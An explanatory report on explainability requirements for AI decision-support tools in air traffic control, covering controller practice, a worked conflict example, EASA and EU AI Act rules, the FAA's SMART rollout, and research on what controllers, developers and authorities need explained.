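# Explainability requirements for AI in air traffic control and other safety-critical work

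## What controllers do, and what it means to explain an AI system to them

An explainability requirement specifies what people must be able to find out about how an AI system reaches its results. In air traffic control, such requirements apply to software that helps controllers keep aircraft apart or helps planners manage the flow of traffic. They matter to the engineers who build the software, the authorities who approve it, and the licensed controllers who act on its advice while talking to pilots. These people do not all need the same information, which is a large part of why good requirements are hard to write.

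### Running a sector

A control centre divides its airspace into sectors and normally puts two controllers on each. The executive controller talks to the pilots, while the planner works out solutions and telephones the neighbouring sectors. En-route controllers, who handle flights in the climb, cruise and early descent, spend most of their effort finding and solving conflicts. *The Area Controller*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, describes their routine as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. Controllers give each aircraft a second or two per scan and try not to leave any unchecked for more than a minute.

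Controllers maintain the separation minimum, the least distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, this is typically either 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher. The figures vary with place and equipment. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 miles for most en-route traffic, allows 3 in certain areas with good radar cover, and requires 10 at roughly 60,000 feet and above.

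A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, so the controller still has time to act. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* (2025), the controller starts with aircraft at the same level, discards the pairs that obviously will not meet, and estimates how close the rest will come. Climbing and descending aircraft take more work, because their speed over the ground changes with height and the controller must check each level they pass through. SKYbrary describes detection as arguably the hardest part of the job, and solving a conflict as relatively straightforward once the controller has seen it. The controller can change an aircraft's level, adjust its speed, send it direct to a later point on its route, or give it a heading to fly (a "vector").

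The controller issues the solution as a clearance, which is an authorisation or instruction sent to the pilot by radio or data link. The UK CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* requires pilots to read back any spoken level, heading or speed instruction, and controllers to listen and correct mistakes at once. According to SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*, when a first vector takes an aircraft off its route, the controller must also tell the pilot how long it is expected to last and give a reason, for which "due to traffic" is enough.

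Each sector has its own frequency. Near the boundary, the controller tells the pilot to contact the next sector, and responsibility for the flight usually follows a few minutes later. Until then, the first controller is still responsible for the flight but can no longer instruct it. The second controller can talk to the crew but should not change the flight's course or level before it crosses the boundary unless the first controller agrees. For a short time while the pilot changes frequency, no controller is in contact with the crew, which is why SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* calls it crucial that aircraft are clear of any potential conflict when they are transferred. Solving a conflict with a manoeuvre close to the boundary can therefore require the planner to make a phone call, which a computer's proposal may or may not take into account.

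### Where AI comes in

Controllers have had computer help with this work for years, much of it from conventional software. One common tool compares predicted trajectories and puts a warning in an aircraft's label on the screen. Another lets the controller try out a clearance before issuing it, and some systems suggest a vector. Learned models can take over or extend these functions by detecting conflicts and proposing resolutions. They can also put arriving aircraft in order for landing, predict delays, such as how late a flight will take off, or support flow management, which matches traffic demand to the capacity of airspace and airports before the aircraft get there.

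Recent American activity has been in flow management. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a press release from June, the agency gave Air Space Intelligence a contract for two linked systems. One will be the core technology of the FAA's national command centre. The other, SMART, forecasts weather and traffic up to months ahead so that planners can adjust schedules before a sector overloads. FLYING reported that SMART would start in September in airspace at and above 24,000 feet, with human controllers still responsible for separation. The FAA launched an AI system that month to support controllers, who still make the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). The AI agents for conflict resolution discussed below are prototypes that run in simulators.

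In older, symbolic AI, a programmer stated the system's logic explicitly. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that a machine-learning algorithm instead extracts patterns from large amounts of data and stores them implicitly, which makes its reasoning hard to retrace.

This happens even in a very small system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a program to steer one aircraft across a grid 40 miles square with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. The program learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. It lost 2 points for each move away from the target and 200 for entering the zone. At every step, a neural network takes six numbers (the aircraft's two position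 coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre) and produces a score for each of three actions: turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right, and flying straight on. The program picks the action with the highest score. The network has two layers of 128 units between input and output, and about 17,800 adjustable numbers in total. An engineer can print all of these numbers, but none of them represents the rule "stay clear of the zone", even though the aircraft does stay clear of it in the sample flight.

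Real sectors are far bigger than this. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) count about 70 headings and 20 levels open to a single aircraft at any moment, and a controller handles many aircraft.

### Three words that people use differently

Theis and colleagues, who reviewed the literature for the German Aerospace Center, found no single established definition of explainability, nor of its neighbours transparency and interpretability. The definition with most weight in European aviation comes from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Explainability, on that definition, is a system's capacity to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. (EASA also separates explanation for developers and auditors from explanation for end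 users, the people who use the output at work.)

A system is transparent if its workings are open to view, whether or not the viewer can understand them. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transparency from explainability using two hypothetical conflict-detection tools for air traffic controllers (ATCOs). The first reveals its neural network's algorithm, which is too complex for controllers to understand, so it is transparent but explains nothing to them. The second displays a plain message that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, while the manufacturer keeps the logic secret for commercial reasons. The paper counts this tool as explainable but not transparent, because controllers can use the message immediately.

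EASA's definition requires information about how the tool arrived at its prediction, but the message in the second case describes only the traffic. An authority that had to approve the tool could do little with that message, though it may be all that matters to a controller checking the radar screen. Whether the tool is "explainable" seems to depend on who is asking, and a requirement that doesn't specify who the explanation is for will be easy to meet on paper.

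*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) uses transparency as an umbrella term for explainability (how a system makes a decision) and interpretability (why it makes it). Fennedy and colleagues instead call the "how" transparency and the "why" explainability. Theis and colleagues cite a definition of interpretability as how correctly and efficiently users can predict the system's results, which could be measured. Depending on the definition, a specification that a tool "shall be transparent" might require the manufacturer to publish the network's internals, or it might require the tool to make sense to working controllers. The usage of Fennedy and colleagues has an advantage for writing requirements because it makes transparency and explainability separate tests. A system can pass one and fail the other, and the two failures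 call for different repairs.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model works in general, while a local one accounts for a single output. In a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, the whole tree is the global explanation and the branch a case followed is the local one. A decision tree of moderate size is readable by design, as is a simple linear formula, which shows the weight of each input. Deep neural networks are not readable in this way, so their developers have to add explanations afterwards, which the literature calls "post-hoc" explanations.

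Mehmeti and colleagues added a local, post-hoc explanation to their routing program. At each step, they calculated how sharply the network's highest score would change if each input changed slightly, and drew the results as a bar chart, known as a saliency map. The bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates were tallest near the zone, and the bar for distance to the target was tallest towards the end of the flight. This looks like what a sensible pilot would attend to. But the zone never moves in the set-up they describe, so the network had no chance during training to learn what a shifted zone would mean, and it is hard to know what a tall bar for those coordinates shows.

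An alternative is to build the system from rules. Kent and colleagues say that rule-based agents are easy to read but seldom check whether a standard manoeuvre is safe in current traffic, so solving one conflict can create a worse one further along. Their design, Agent Mallard, picks from a ranked list of tactics that controllers would recognise. Before accepting a tactic, it simulates the next hour of traffic, with variations in wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. Each instruction can be traced to a known tactic and a particular conflict. The evidence so far consists of walkthroughs with British controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, and the design depends on airspace with fixed, well-spaced routes.

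Readable rules also don't guarantee that a controller will understand what the system is doing. Procter and colleagues had controllers watch two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises plans for many aircraft at once. The controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret, but they were baffled when it kept one aircraft on a vector long after a competent colleague would have let it resume its route: "we don't understand why it's still being vectored". An engineer could presumably have found the rule responsible, but the controllers wanted a reason that made sense in terms of air traffic control, and there may not have been one.

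### Two aircraft and one advisory

The following constructed example is simplified to have no wind, constant speeds and instantaneous turns. Aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, at the same level, both at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and B is 44.

A reaches the crossing point after 5 minutes, when B is 4 miles short of it. They are still getting closer at that moment. The distance d between them after t minutes follows from Pythagoras:

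d² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

This is smallest when 8t = 42, which is after 5.25 minutes. A is then 2 miles beyond the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it, so the distance between them is 4/√2, or about 2.8 miles. The required minimum separation is 5 miles and neither aircraft will change level, so this is a conflict.

Whenever two aircraft at equal speeds cross at right angles, the closest distance between them is the gap at the moment the first one reaches the crossing point divided by √2, or about 70% of that gap. Controllers know this as a rule of thumb. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* puts the gap needed at the crossing point at 7.2 miles if the aircraft are to stay 5 miles apart. The figure rises to 10 miles for tracks that meet at 120 degrees, which is closer to head-on.

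An AI system now displays an advisory, a proposed instruction that the controller may accept, change or reject. The advisory is for B to turn off its track and rejoin it before the crossing, which adds 4 miles to its flight and delays it by half a minute. When A reaches the crossing point, B is then 8 miles short of it instead of 4. Half a minute later the two aircraft are closest, 5.7 miles (8/√2) apart, which is 0.7 miles more than the required separation.

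A controller might well have solved it differently. According to SKYbrary, the usual technique for crossing traffic is to turn the second aircraft towards the first, so that it passes behind. A is on B's left. If B turned left by just 5 degrees now and held that heading, the two would pass at 5.4 miles, whereas fitting a 4-mile detour into the space before the crossing takes a turn of about 25 degrees. The larger turn leaves slightly more room. The AI system may also have used information that this sketch leaves out, such as a third aircraft to the west or the edge of the sector, or the larger turn may be a quirk of its training. The controller cannot tell from the advisory alone, and has about five minutes to decide, with other aircraft on the frequency. An engineer studying the same advisory next week will have the logs, the model and plenty of time. What would each of them want to know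 about it?

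## Establish what the rules require

As of December 2026, no AI-specific rule in force in Europe sets out what a controller, an engineer or an authority must be able to find out about aircraft B's advisory from its makers. EASA has published long guidance and has proposed rules that build on it. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, rulemakers must carry the Act's requirements over into aviation, but they have not finished doing so. A company building such a tool now has to work largely from drafts and needs to know which of them an authority can hold it to.

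### EASA's guidance and the rules that are to follow

The central text is EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). In the foreword, EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It is mainly meant to show applicants early what EASA is likely to expect when they seek approval. Its two air traffic cases are predicting climb and descent rates and spacing arriving aircraft, so neither covers resolving en-route conflicts.

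A regulator can make guidance of this kind a requirement for individual projects. EASA does this through a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with novel features that the existing specifications do not cover. It issued one in April 2022, after applicants had proposed building neural networks into aircraft systems. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), EASA found nothing adequate on explainability in the specifications for small aeroplanes, so it asked the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper. EASA's 2023 AI Roadmap describes special conditions as the way the agency was already applying the concept papers to certification projects. A team building an air traffic tool should therefore ask its authority at the outset whether it will use the Concept Paper, and which issue.

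EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its planned general rules, takes Issue 02 as the starting point. EASA plans to produce a generic framework for trustworthy AI, then guidance on complying with it, and then changes to the rules of each aviation domain. It intends to amend regulations including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing.

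EASA published the generic framework on 10 November 2025 as a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until 10 February 2026. A second NPA, which EASA planned for 2026, is to connect the framework to existing aviation regulations, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article. In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent AI work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and included NPA 2025-07 but no second NPA. Without that link to existing regulations, adopting the first NPA would probably not oblige an air traffic service provider to explain anything, because the regulation on air traffic services would not yet refer to the new specifications.

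The NPA seems to change the status of the explainability guidance more than its content. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site, describes a draft specification on human-centred design that would require AI systems to provide operational explainability, meaning explanation for end users. Applicants would also have to document how they comply. EASA told Halldale that the aim is for operators to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely when necessary. That aim is narrower than EASA's definition of explainability, which concerns how a system produces its results. If the advisory tool warned the controller that its wind data was 20 minutes old, for example, the warning would serve that aim but would not explain why B should turn.

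According to 120magl, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, and combinations of machine learning with symbolic AI where the safety impact is high. The makers of a conflict-resolution tool would therefore have to settle early whether a wrong advisory could have catastrophic effects. They could argue that it could not, because a controller checks every advisory, but that argument depends on how well the controller can recognise a bad one. Explainability may therefore help determine whether the draft covers the tool at all.

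EASA published a draft of the next version of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). On 5 December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called the document "Proposed Issue 3". The draft keeps the distinction between explanation for end users and explanation for developers and authorities. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which the end user is remote or absent. The guidance would therefore newly cover systems like the routing program by Mehmeti and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning.

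Some rule-based agents may fall outside EASA's draft. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, reports that EASA counts a system as symbolic AI if a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base, but not if a programmer wrote every rule by hand. Hawk, the rule-following agent that Procter and colleagues showed to controllers, might therefore count as conventional software, yet one of its vectors still baffled them. Controllers can need an explanation whatever technique a tool uses, so it makes sense to apply the explainability objectives to conventional decision tools as well.

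The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules than EASA proposes. It told Halldale that a "black box", whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, is unsuitable for safety-critical work, including air traffic control. EASA accepts that engineers cannot trace a learned model's output back to a written requirement the way they can with ordinary software. According to the blog post, EASA would instead have engineers show that the output arose within the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the AI component was designed and its performance assured.

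Agent Mallard could probably meet the pilots' demand, because engineers can trace its instructions. On a strict reading, neither a deep network nor the small network in the routing program could meet it. If EASA adopted that reading, it would rule out most of the systems it is trying to regulate. But the pilots' objection to the substitute is reasonable, because an investigator who knows that the tool was operating in conditions it was designed for still does not know why it gave a bad advisory.

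### Who gets an explanation at each level

EASA distinguishes development explainability, which serves the people who build, approve or investigate a system, from operational explainability, which serves end users during the task. Issue 02 covers development explainability in its chapter on AI assurance, alongside the guidance on training and testing models, and operational explainability in its chapter on human factors. In a large company, different departments would probably handle the two chapters, so it is worth checking that neither has assumed the other is handling explainability.

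Every system needs development explainability, and the depth required depends on criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. Requirements for operational explainability depend on the AI level, EASA's measure of how much authority people have given the system. The examples in this table are hypothetical and continue the case of aircraft A and B.

| Level | Division of work | Example | Operational explainability in Issue 02 |
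|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI improves the information; the person decides | The tool marks A and B as a conflict, with a closest distance of 2.8 miles | Nothing beyond existing practice |
| 1B | AI helps the person choose | The tool proposes a turn for B, which the controller accepts, changes or rejects | Specific guidance begins here |
| 2A | AI acts towards the person's goal; the person can override it | The controller assigns the conflict to the tool, which chooses a turn and sends it to B by data link | Needed |
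| 2B | AI and the person share a goal and divide the work | The tool takes the crossing conflicts and the controller takes the rest, and they reassign aircraft as traffic changes | Needed |
| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person can step in | The tool runs the sector and alerts a remote controller if it cannot separate A and B | Needed by the remote controller |
| 3B | AI decides and acts alone | The tool runs the sector with no controller | None, because no end user remains |

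EASA's current scale also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. If he is right, the distinction between Levels 1A and 1B will matter most for some time. The forecast is about approvals, so we can infer little from it about when developers will have systems ready to submit.

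The scale reasonably assumes that the more a system decides, the more a person needs to know to stay in charge of it. This assumption works best in the middle of the table.

At 1A, the risk is a conflict that the tool fails to mark. Suppose B is climbing and a learned model wrongly predicts that it will be safely above A's level before their tracks cross. The tool marks nothing, so the controller has no output to question, and their attention is directed away from the one pair that needs it. This could do more damage than a poor suggestion at 1B, which the controller can at least compare with their own solution.

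Still, there is a good argument for EASA's line. Controllers can check a marked conflict on the radar screen, and a text explaining each one would add reading to an already rapid scan. At Level 1A, they probably need a global explanation instead, given in training, of the situations in which the tool tends to miss conflicts. Existing practice may cover that, if the people who write the training know what those situations are. The same need can arise at Level 0. If the climb model feeds a conventional warning tool instead of the controller's display, no end user is in direct contact with the AI, but its errors still reach the controller.

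At 3B, someone may still need information during the operation even though there is "no end user". Suppose the tool runs the sector alone and a supervisor in the control centre is responsible for it. The tool turns B by 25 degrees near the boundary, and the controller of the next sector phones to ask what is going on. The supervisor has minutes to decide whether to leave the sector as it is, reduce the traffic entering it, or call in a human crew. Development explainability would let an engineer reconstruct the turn from the logs afterwards, but that would be too late to help the supervisor or the other controller.

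EASA could reply that a supervisor who can take the sector back is overseeing it, so the system belongs at 3A. This answers the objection, but hardly any real sector would then qualify as 3B, because somebody in the building can nearly always stop the traffic. The descriptions of 3B also differ slightly. Mitchell describes it as decisions that people cannot override, while the blog post on Proposed Issue 03 describes it as having no human involved. A supervisor who has no override but must still answer for the result fits Mitchell's description but not the blog's.

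Proposed Issue 03 partly fills the gap. The blog post describes two new arrangements: remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate, independent system monitors the first. A separate system might well catch a bad turn, but it cannot take responsibility for one. In its September paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask, among other questions, "who remains responsible" under advanced automation. A safer rule for a specification is to provide operational explanation to anyone who must act on the output, or answer for it, while the traffic is still moving, which would cover the supervisor at any level.

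### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for measuring explainability in working AI systems, summarises two requirements relevant to explanation that the Act sets for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which in air traffic control would normally mean the service provider, not the individual controller. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to override the system's decisions.

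Neither article applies directly to an air traffic tool. They reach aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, when rulemakers adopt aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". Rulemakers must therefore consider those requirements but need not copy them. EASA appears to be using that freedom to go further in one respect. 120magl links the NPA's specification on operational explainability to Article 13, so that a duty to inform the organisation becomes a duty to explain things to the person using the tool.

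The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products under one group of EU product-safety laws.

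Neither date is a deadline for the makers of an air traffic tool, who are waiting for the aviation rules that will set their obligations. Rulemakers must already take Articles 13 and 14 into account, because Article 108, which instructs them to do so, was not postponed and the Act's general application date has passed.

A compliance team should check two further changes made by the Omnibus. It amends the basic aviation regulation directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out, so older copies are out of date. It also narrows the definition of "safety component", according to a European Parliament summary, which matters because Article 108 concerns only safety components. A tool that proposes turns to keep aircraft apart is presumably one, but a tool that reschedules flights to cut delays and save fuel may not be.

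### The United States and the United Kingdom

The FAA's SMART software is one such scheduling tool. The FAA began using it on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports, and announced on 10 November that it was extending it to all 22 en-route centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing to predict congestion. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Managers there decide whether to act on them. The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

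This looks like Level 1B on EASA's scale, since people decide whether to follow the software's proposals. Who should get the explanation is less clear. The specialists in Washington work with the system's data, but the local manager who makes the decision receives a recommendation that has already passed through two other offices. Explaining the outputs to the specialists could fully satisfy a requirement to explain them to the direct user, even if the manager got only a list of flights to move.

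The chain of human reviewers may also check less than it seems to. EASA suggested in its September paper that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". A local manager can judge whether a recommendation suits the facility's staffing that day, but verifying the underlying forecast would take a second forecast.

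The FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so the same agency bought SMART, uses it and sets the safety standards. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the system until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The agency may have had good evidence for its decision, but the lawmakers had no published standard to compare it with. EASA has spent several years drafting such a standard, for systems that are mostly not yet in service.

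The United Kingdom has left the EU, so neither the AI Act nor EASA's coming rules will bind a British service provider. The UK CAA has put a copy of EASA's 2022 special condition out for public consultation. The condition was written for small aeroplanes, not ground equipment, and it refers to the first issue of the Concept Paper, from December 2021, which dealt only with Level 1. If the CAA adopted the condition unchanged, aircraft makers would be using guidance that EASA has since revised. A company selling the advisory tool to a British control centre would still have to agree the tool's explainability requirements with the CAA in some other way.

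A company that sells the same tool in all three places can at least take its vocabulary from TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in September 2025. Its use is voluntary, and because it covers every industry, it cannot specify how many seconds a controller has to read something. ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so a requirement that follows this definition has to name its audience.

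ISO/IEC defines transparency differently from Fennedy and colleagues. Under its definition, a system is transparent if the relevant people receive appropriate information about it, which can include its performance and limitations as well as its components. Giving controllers the network's algorithm would hardly meet this definition. The specification also warns that disclosing the wrong information can breach security or confidentiality, and manufacturers with trade secrets are sure to raise this point. It names ten kinds of stakeholder with differing aims, including AI users, developers, data providers, auditors and regulators, and leaves each industry to work out who they are.

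## List who needs explanations, and for what

A literature review by Theis and colleagues sorts the people who need explanations in air traffic control into two main groups, developers and end users, and describes what each group wants to know. This split is a sensible first draft, but some of the review's own sources divide people differently, and several people who would have to deal with the advisory for aircraft B belong to neither group.

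### What the review found

To prepare guidelines for an AI pilot and an AI "co-controller", Theis and colleagues asked what information people need to find an AI system explainable, what information they need to accept it, and which ways of presenting information they trust. Between August and October 2022, they searched Web of Science, Google Scholar, NASA's report server and several German library catalogues. Their search combined "artificial intelligence" with "explainability", "traceability" or "acceptance", and with a list of AI tasks such as "automatic planning" and "computer vision". After screening titles and abstracts, they assessed 109 records in detail and analysed 48 of them, the oldest of which dated from 1980. These were 32 journal articles, 13 conference papers and 3 technical reports.

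The review's main finding is that developers need to see the model's internal operations, such as how heavily it weights each input, and how its inputs relate to its outputs. End users need reasons for the system's results and behaviour. The review classes controllers, doctors and operators of space systems as domain experts, meaning end users who know their work thoroughly but have little background in AI. They want reasons in the terms of their profession. A doctor, for instance, wants to know how relevant a result is for different groups of patients.

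A developer studying the advisory for aircraft B might ask how strongly the network's choice of turn depends on B's distance from the crossing point. The controller would rather hear that a third aircraft to the west rules out a left turn.

According to the review, people generally understand an explanation best when it compares the result with another possible result, or with the system's result at another time. A controller who would have turned B 5 degrees left wants to know why the system chose a larger turn. "A and B are in conflict" doesn't answer that question, because a conflict would justify either turn equally well. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of heart specialists' views on AI explanations, offers some support from medicine. It cites research on sepsis treatment in which clinicians found comparisons of alternative treatments particularly persuasive.

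The review also found that most techniques for explaining a single output give end users far more detail than they need. It recommends several levels of detail, to suit the situation and the attention a person can spare. It also reports that information about causes helps people decide in unfamiliar situations but can make people who already know the field less confident and less accurate. This complicates design for experienced controllers, but the finding comes from general research on explanation, so it needs to be tested with controllers before it can justify withholding causes from them.

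People accept a system more readily when they know what it is useful for, how well it performs, where its limits lie and how it might fail. Error margins also help, as does knowing that colleagues trust the system. Anyone writing a specification should be careful about including colleagues' trust, because a note on the screen that most colleagues had accepted similar advisories would probably make a controller more likely to accept the turn for B, whether or not the turn was safe.

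Explanations do not reliably produce trust. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten clinical studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

On presentation, Theis and colleagues found most support for natural language and visual displays, especially in combination.

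### How far the review can be relied on

The review's record counts do not agree. The abstract gives 236 articles and the method section 521. The sources listed in the method section add up to 511, and the researchers then report losing ten records in an export and removing one duplicate, which should leave 500. They may have added the ten lost records to 511 instead of subtracting them, which gives 521. The findings rest on the 48 articles, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn them, but another team would struggle to reproduce the selection.

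A bigger problem for this report is that the search terms do not include aviation or air traffic. The review does list information that would help people accept an air traffic control system, including routes, clearances, the positions of other aircraft and the "position of own vehicle". But controllers have no vehicle, and the list comes from a NASA report on software for flying unmanned aircraft, so it probably describes what a pilot needs. Theis and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements still need validation in each domain, and at the time of writing they were running a two-day workshop with nine German and Austrian controllers.

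The split between the two groups is also less clear in the body of the review than in its conclusions. In some of the 48 articles, end users ask for statistics about the model and for information about the algorithm and the quality of the data (whether it is complete, free of duplicates, timely, valid, accurate and consistent). According to the conclusion, end users want the model's statistics only occasionally.

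Other research suggests that interest in data, at least, is common. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), which surveyed earlier work on user groups, found that people want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* argues that doctors need to know where the data came from, what the risk of bias is, and how well the model performs. In the earlier example of wind data that was 20 minutes old, data quality mattered to the controller at least as much as to the developer.

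Developers' needs have been studied less. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) asked developers about two popular attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output. Half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit for finding faults, and the other half were neutral. Less experienced participants ranged from uncertain to sceptical. So even if developers want to see a model's internals, the usual techniques may not give them what they need.

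### Controllers and drone operators compared

One way to test the split is to ask people from different groups the same questions. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), which compares software providers with dairy farmers, notes that little research has examined how end users receive the explanations that developers build into real systems. In air traffic, the closest study compares two kinds of end user. For *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, Zou and Borst (2023) gave a questionnaire about automated drone traffic to 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone operators and engineers from Europe and China.

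The participants imagined supervising software that reroutes drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. They read descriptions of 20 items of information and rated how useful each would be, from "not at all" to "extremely". They did this for a single drone, for several drones at once, and for a failure in which the software could find no safe path.

Zou and Borst based the items on a taxonomy of seven categories. "Operational transparency" covers what the traffic is doing, and "engineering transparency" covers how the software works. The last column here applies the categories to the advisory for B, with invented details where the example gives none.

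| Type | Category | Question it answers | For aircraft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Solution | What is the proposal? | Turn off the track by about 25 degrees, then rejoin it |
| Operational | Purpose | What is it for? | To keep A and B apart with little delay |
| Operational | Expected outcomes | What will happen? | A closest distance of 5.7 miles instead of 2.8 |
| Both | Domain constraints | What limits any solution? | The separation minimum, the sector boundary, the wind |
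| Engineering | Explored solutions | What else did the software try? | A 5-degree left turn; a climb |
| Engineering | Cost values | How did it score the options? | A penalty for each extra mile |
| Engineering | Computational process | How did it search? | The order in which it tried the turns |

Controllers and drone operators both rated operational information as more useful than engineering information. The difference was statistically significant among controllers (p < 0.001) and drone operators (p = 0.004). One controller wanted to know the reason for a route and its disadvantages, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful".

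Those two figures overstate the evidence. The test ranks the differences between paired ratings and adds up the ranks. With one pair per person, the total for 12 people cannot exceed 78 (1 + 2 + … + 12), but the published totals are 544 and 493.5. The analysis must have counted each person several times, presumably once for each situation. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) extended the study with a second round of ratings and published totals that fit one pair per person. The preference looks solid, at least for these participants, because it held in both groups (p < 0.01), with effect sizes of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means that everybody leaned the same way.

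Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher when the software failed than in the case with several drones, although the study reports no significant difference from the case with one drone. One participant said that "everything allowing to understand why the system fails is useful". This is a problem for any scheme that assigns one kind of explanation to each job, because a controller may have no interest in the tool's workings during an ordinary shift but want to know a good deal about them when it stops finding solutions.

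The 2023 study found no significant difference between controllers and drone operators, and suggested that one design might suit both. But with 12 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the groups' comments did differ. Drone operators liked to see the probability of a loss of separation. Controllers preferred to see its location and the predicted minimum distance, and one objected that "ATC does not control considering probability". Such figures may also call for caution because *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, 2021) found that people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numbers.

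Controllers also disagreed more among themselves than drone operators did. More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings, according to the 2026 article. After seeing drawings of the displays, controllers rated the information as less useful for a single drone and more useful for several. A team that gathers requirements with only a written list should expect some answers to change once people see the displays.

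This is limited evidence about B. Participants handled no live traffic and chose mostly from the researchers' list, although they could add to it. They imagined a conventional route planner, which searches step by step and can display the routes it rejected, whereas a learned network may never have generated alternatives to display. For learned systems, Zou and Borst propose engineering categories that cover the training data, the training algorithm and the trained model, but they have not yet validated them. They surveyed only operational users, so their results cannot show what developers or authorities want.

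### Ships and hospitals

In shipping, the person in charge needs similar explanations, plus one that the drone study didn't list. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues describe transparency as disclosing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. These three items correspond closely to the solution, purpose and expected outcomes in the drone taxonomy.

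Theis and colleagues cite a study of autonomous vessels in which operators and crew also wanted to know where the AI's control ended and theirs began, and when to intervene. A controller who decides on every advisory (EASA's Level 1B) hardly needs this information, but it could be what controllers need most when they and the tool divide the conflicts between them (Level 2B).

In the same study, developers, engineers and expert users wanted information about the models and the training data, which groups some end users with the developers. Passengers, who bear the risk but don't operate the system or make any decisions, wanted confirmation that the vessel could detect and avoid other objects.

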